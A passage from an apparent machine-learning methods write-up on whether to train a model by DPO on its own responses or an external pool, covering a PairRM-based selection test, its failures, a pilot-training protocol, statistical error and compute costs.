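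With PairRM as judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses won 62% of comparisons against the UltraFeedback pool, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. By this test, Llama should train on its own data and the other two on the pool, and those were the better choices in the first round of DPO.

The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, across five targets with three starting points each. This is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because the better source never changed for four of the targets: own data was always better for Llama, and the pool was always better for Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, sometimes by less than a point. The better source changed during training only for Zephyr, where the test was right in two of three cases.

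The test's prediction was wrong after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. The score of 0.58 favored more of its own data, but training on the pool then added 8.5 points, and training on more of its own data added only 5.5. The experimenters attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time against the pool's in a separate length-controlled comparison. PairRM and that comparison gave opposite results about which source was better, so the test can fail when its judge and the evaluator of the final model prefer different responses.

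The test also doesn't account for how familiar the responses are to the model being trained. ArmoRM scored Qwen2.5-72B's responses above those of Llama and Gemma, so the test would probably have selected Qwen's, but both models did slightly better when trained on their own. A high-scoring external source is therefore worth testing before adopting.

The four comparisons for one prompt aren't independent, so the sampling error with 100 prompts is between 2.5 and 5 percentage points. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 isn't enough to make the choice. With 500 prompts, the error is at most 2.2 points.

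### A small pilot

When the test is inconclusive, or when safety matters, a developer can train a model on each source and compare the results. About 5,000 prompts should be enough to see large differences. The Open Assistant datasets of Pan and colleagues were slightly smaller, and training on them raised the win rate by 2.5 to 8.2 points. The prompts should resemble the intended use and include some harmful requests.

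The target and the external model each write five responses to every prompt, and one judge scores all ten. The developer then builds three datasets by pairing the best response with the worst: one from the target's five responses, one from the external model's five, and one from five picked at random from the ten. Choosing from all ten would give the mixed dataset an unfair advantage. The judge's scores alone should decide the labels, regardless of which model wrote each response.

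All three runs start from the same checkpoint, use equal numbers of pairs, and are tuned over the same set of learning rates. Each needs a few repetitions, because a one-point lead in a single run could be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their runs five times, the length-controlled win rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points.

The helpfulness test needs new prompts, a correction for response length, and a judge that did not rank the training pairs and comes from a different model family than the external writer. A few dozen blind comparisons by people can show whether that judge is misleading. A separate safety test should contain both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky. With 500 harmful prompts, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Both tests should also be run on the starting model as a baseline.

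The loss curve gives an earlier warning. For a single pair with DPO loss $L$, the weight left in the gradient is $1 - e^{-L}$, so a loss of 0.05 leaves about a tenth of the starting weight. If the loss on one dataset drops that far within the first few steps while the own pairs still stand near 0.5, the target has probably found an easy difference between the writers. Other signs point the same way:

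- Nearly all training pairs have a positive margin, but the answers to new prompts have hardly improved.
- A classifier that sees only length and formatting can predict which response is chosen.
- The chosen responses become much less probable during training. This can also happen when the two responses are too similar, so the developer should read some of the new answers before changing the data.

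Generating responses usually takes more computation than ranking them, because a model produces a response one token at a time, while a reward model reads a finished one in a single pass. In this pilot, a 72-billion-parameter external model would use roughly eight-ninths of the sampling computation if the target model has 9 billion parameters and the responses are equally long. A large prompted judge can narrow or reverse the difference between generating and ranking, particularly if it reads each pair in both orders.

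Sampling more than five responses per prompt may not be worth the expense. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, the benefit levelled off at about five, and two responses with borrowed openings did as well as five that the model wrote entirely itself. If two sources tie on helpfulness and safety, the cheaper one is the sensible choice. For a developer training several models, that may be the external source, because external responses can be reused for each model, while a model's own responses have to be sampled again for each new one.
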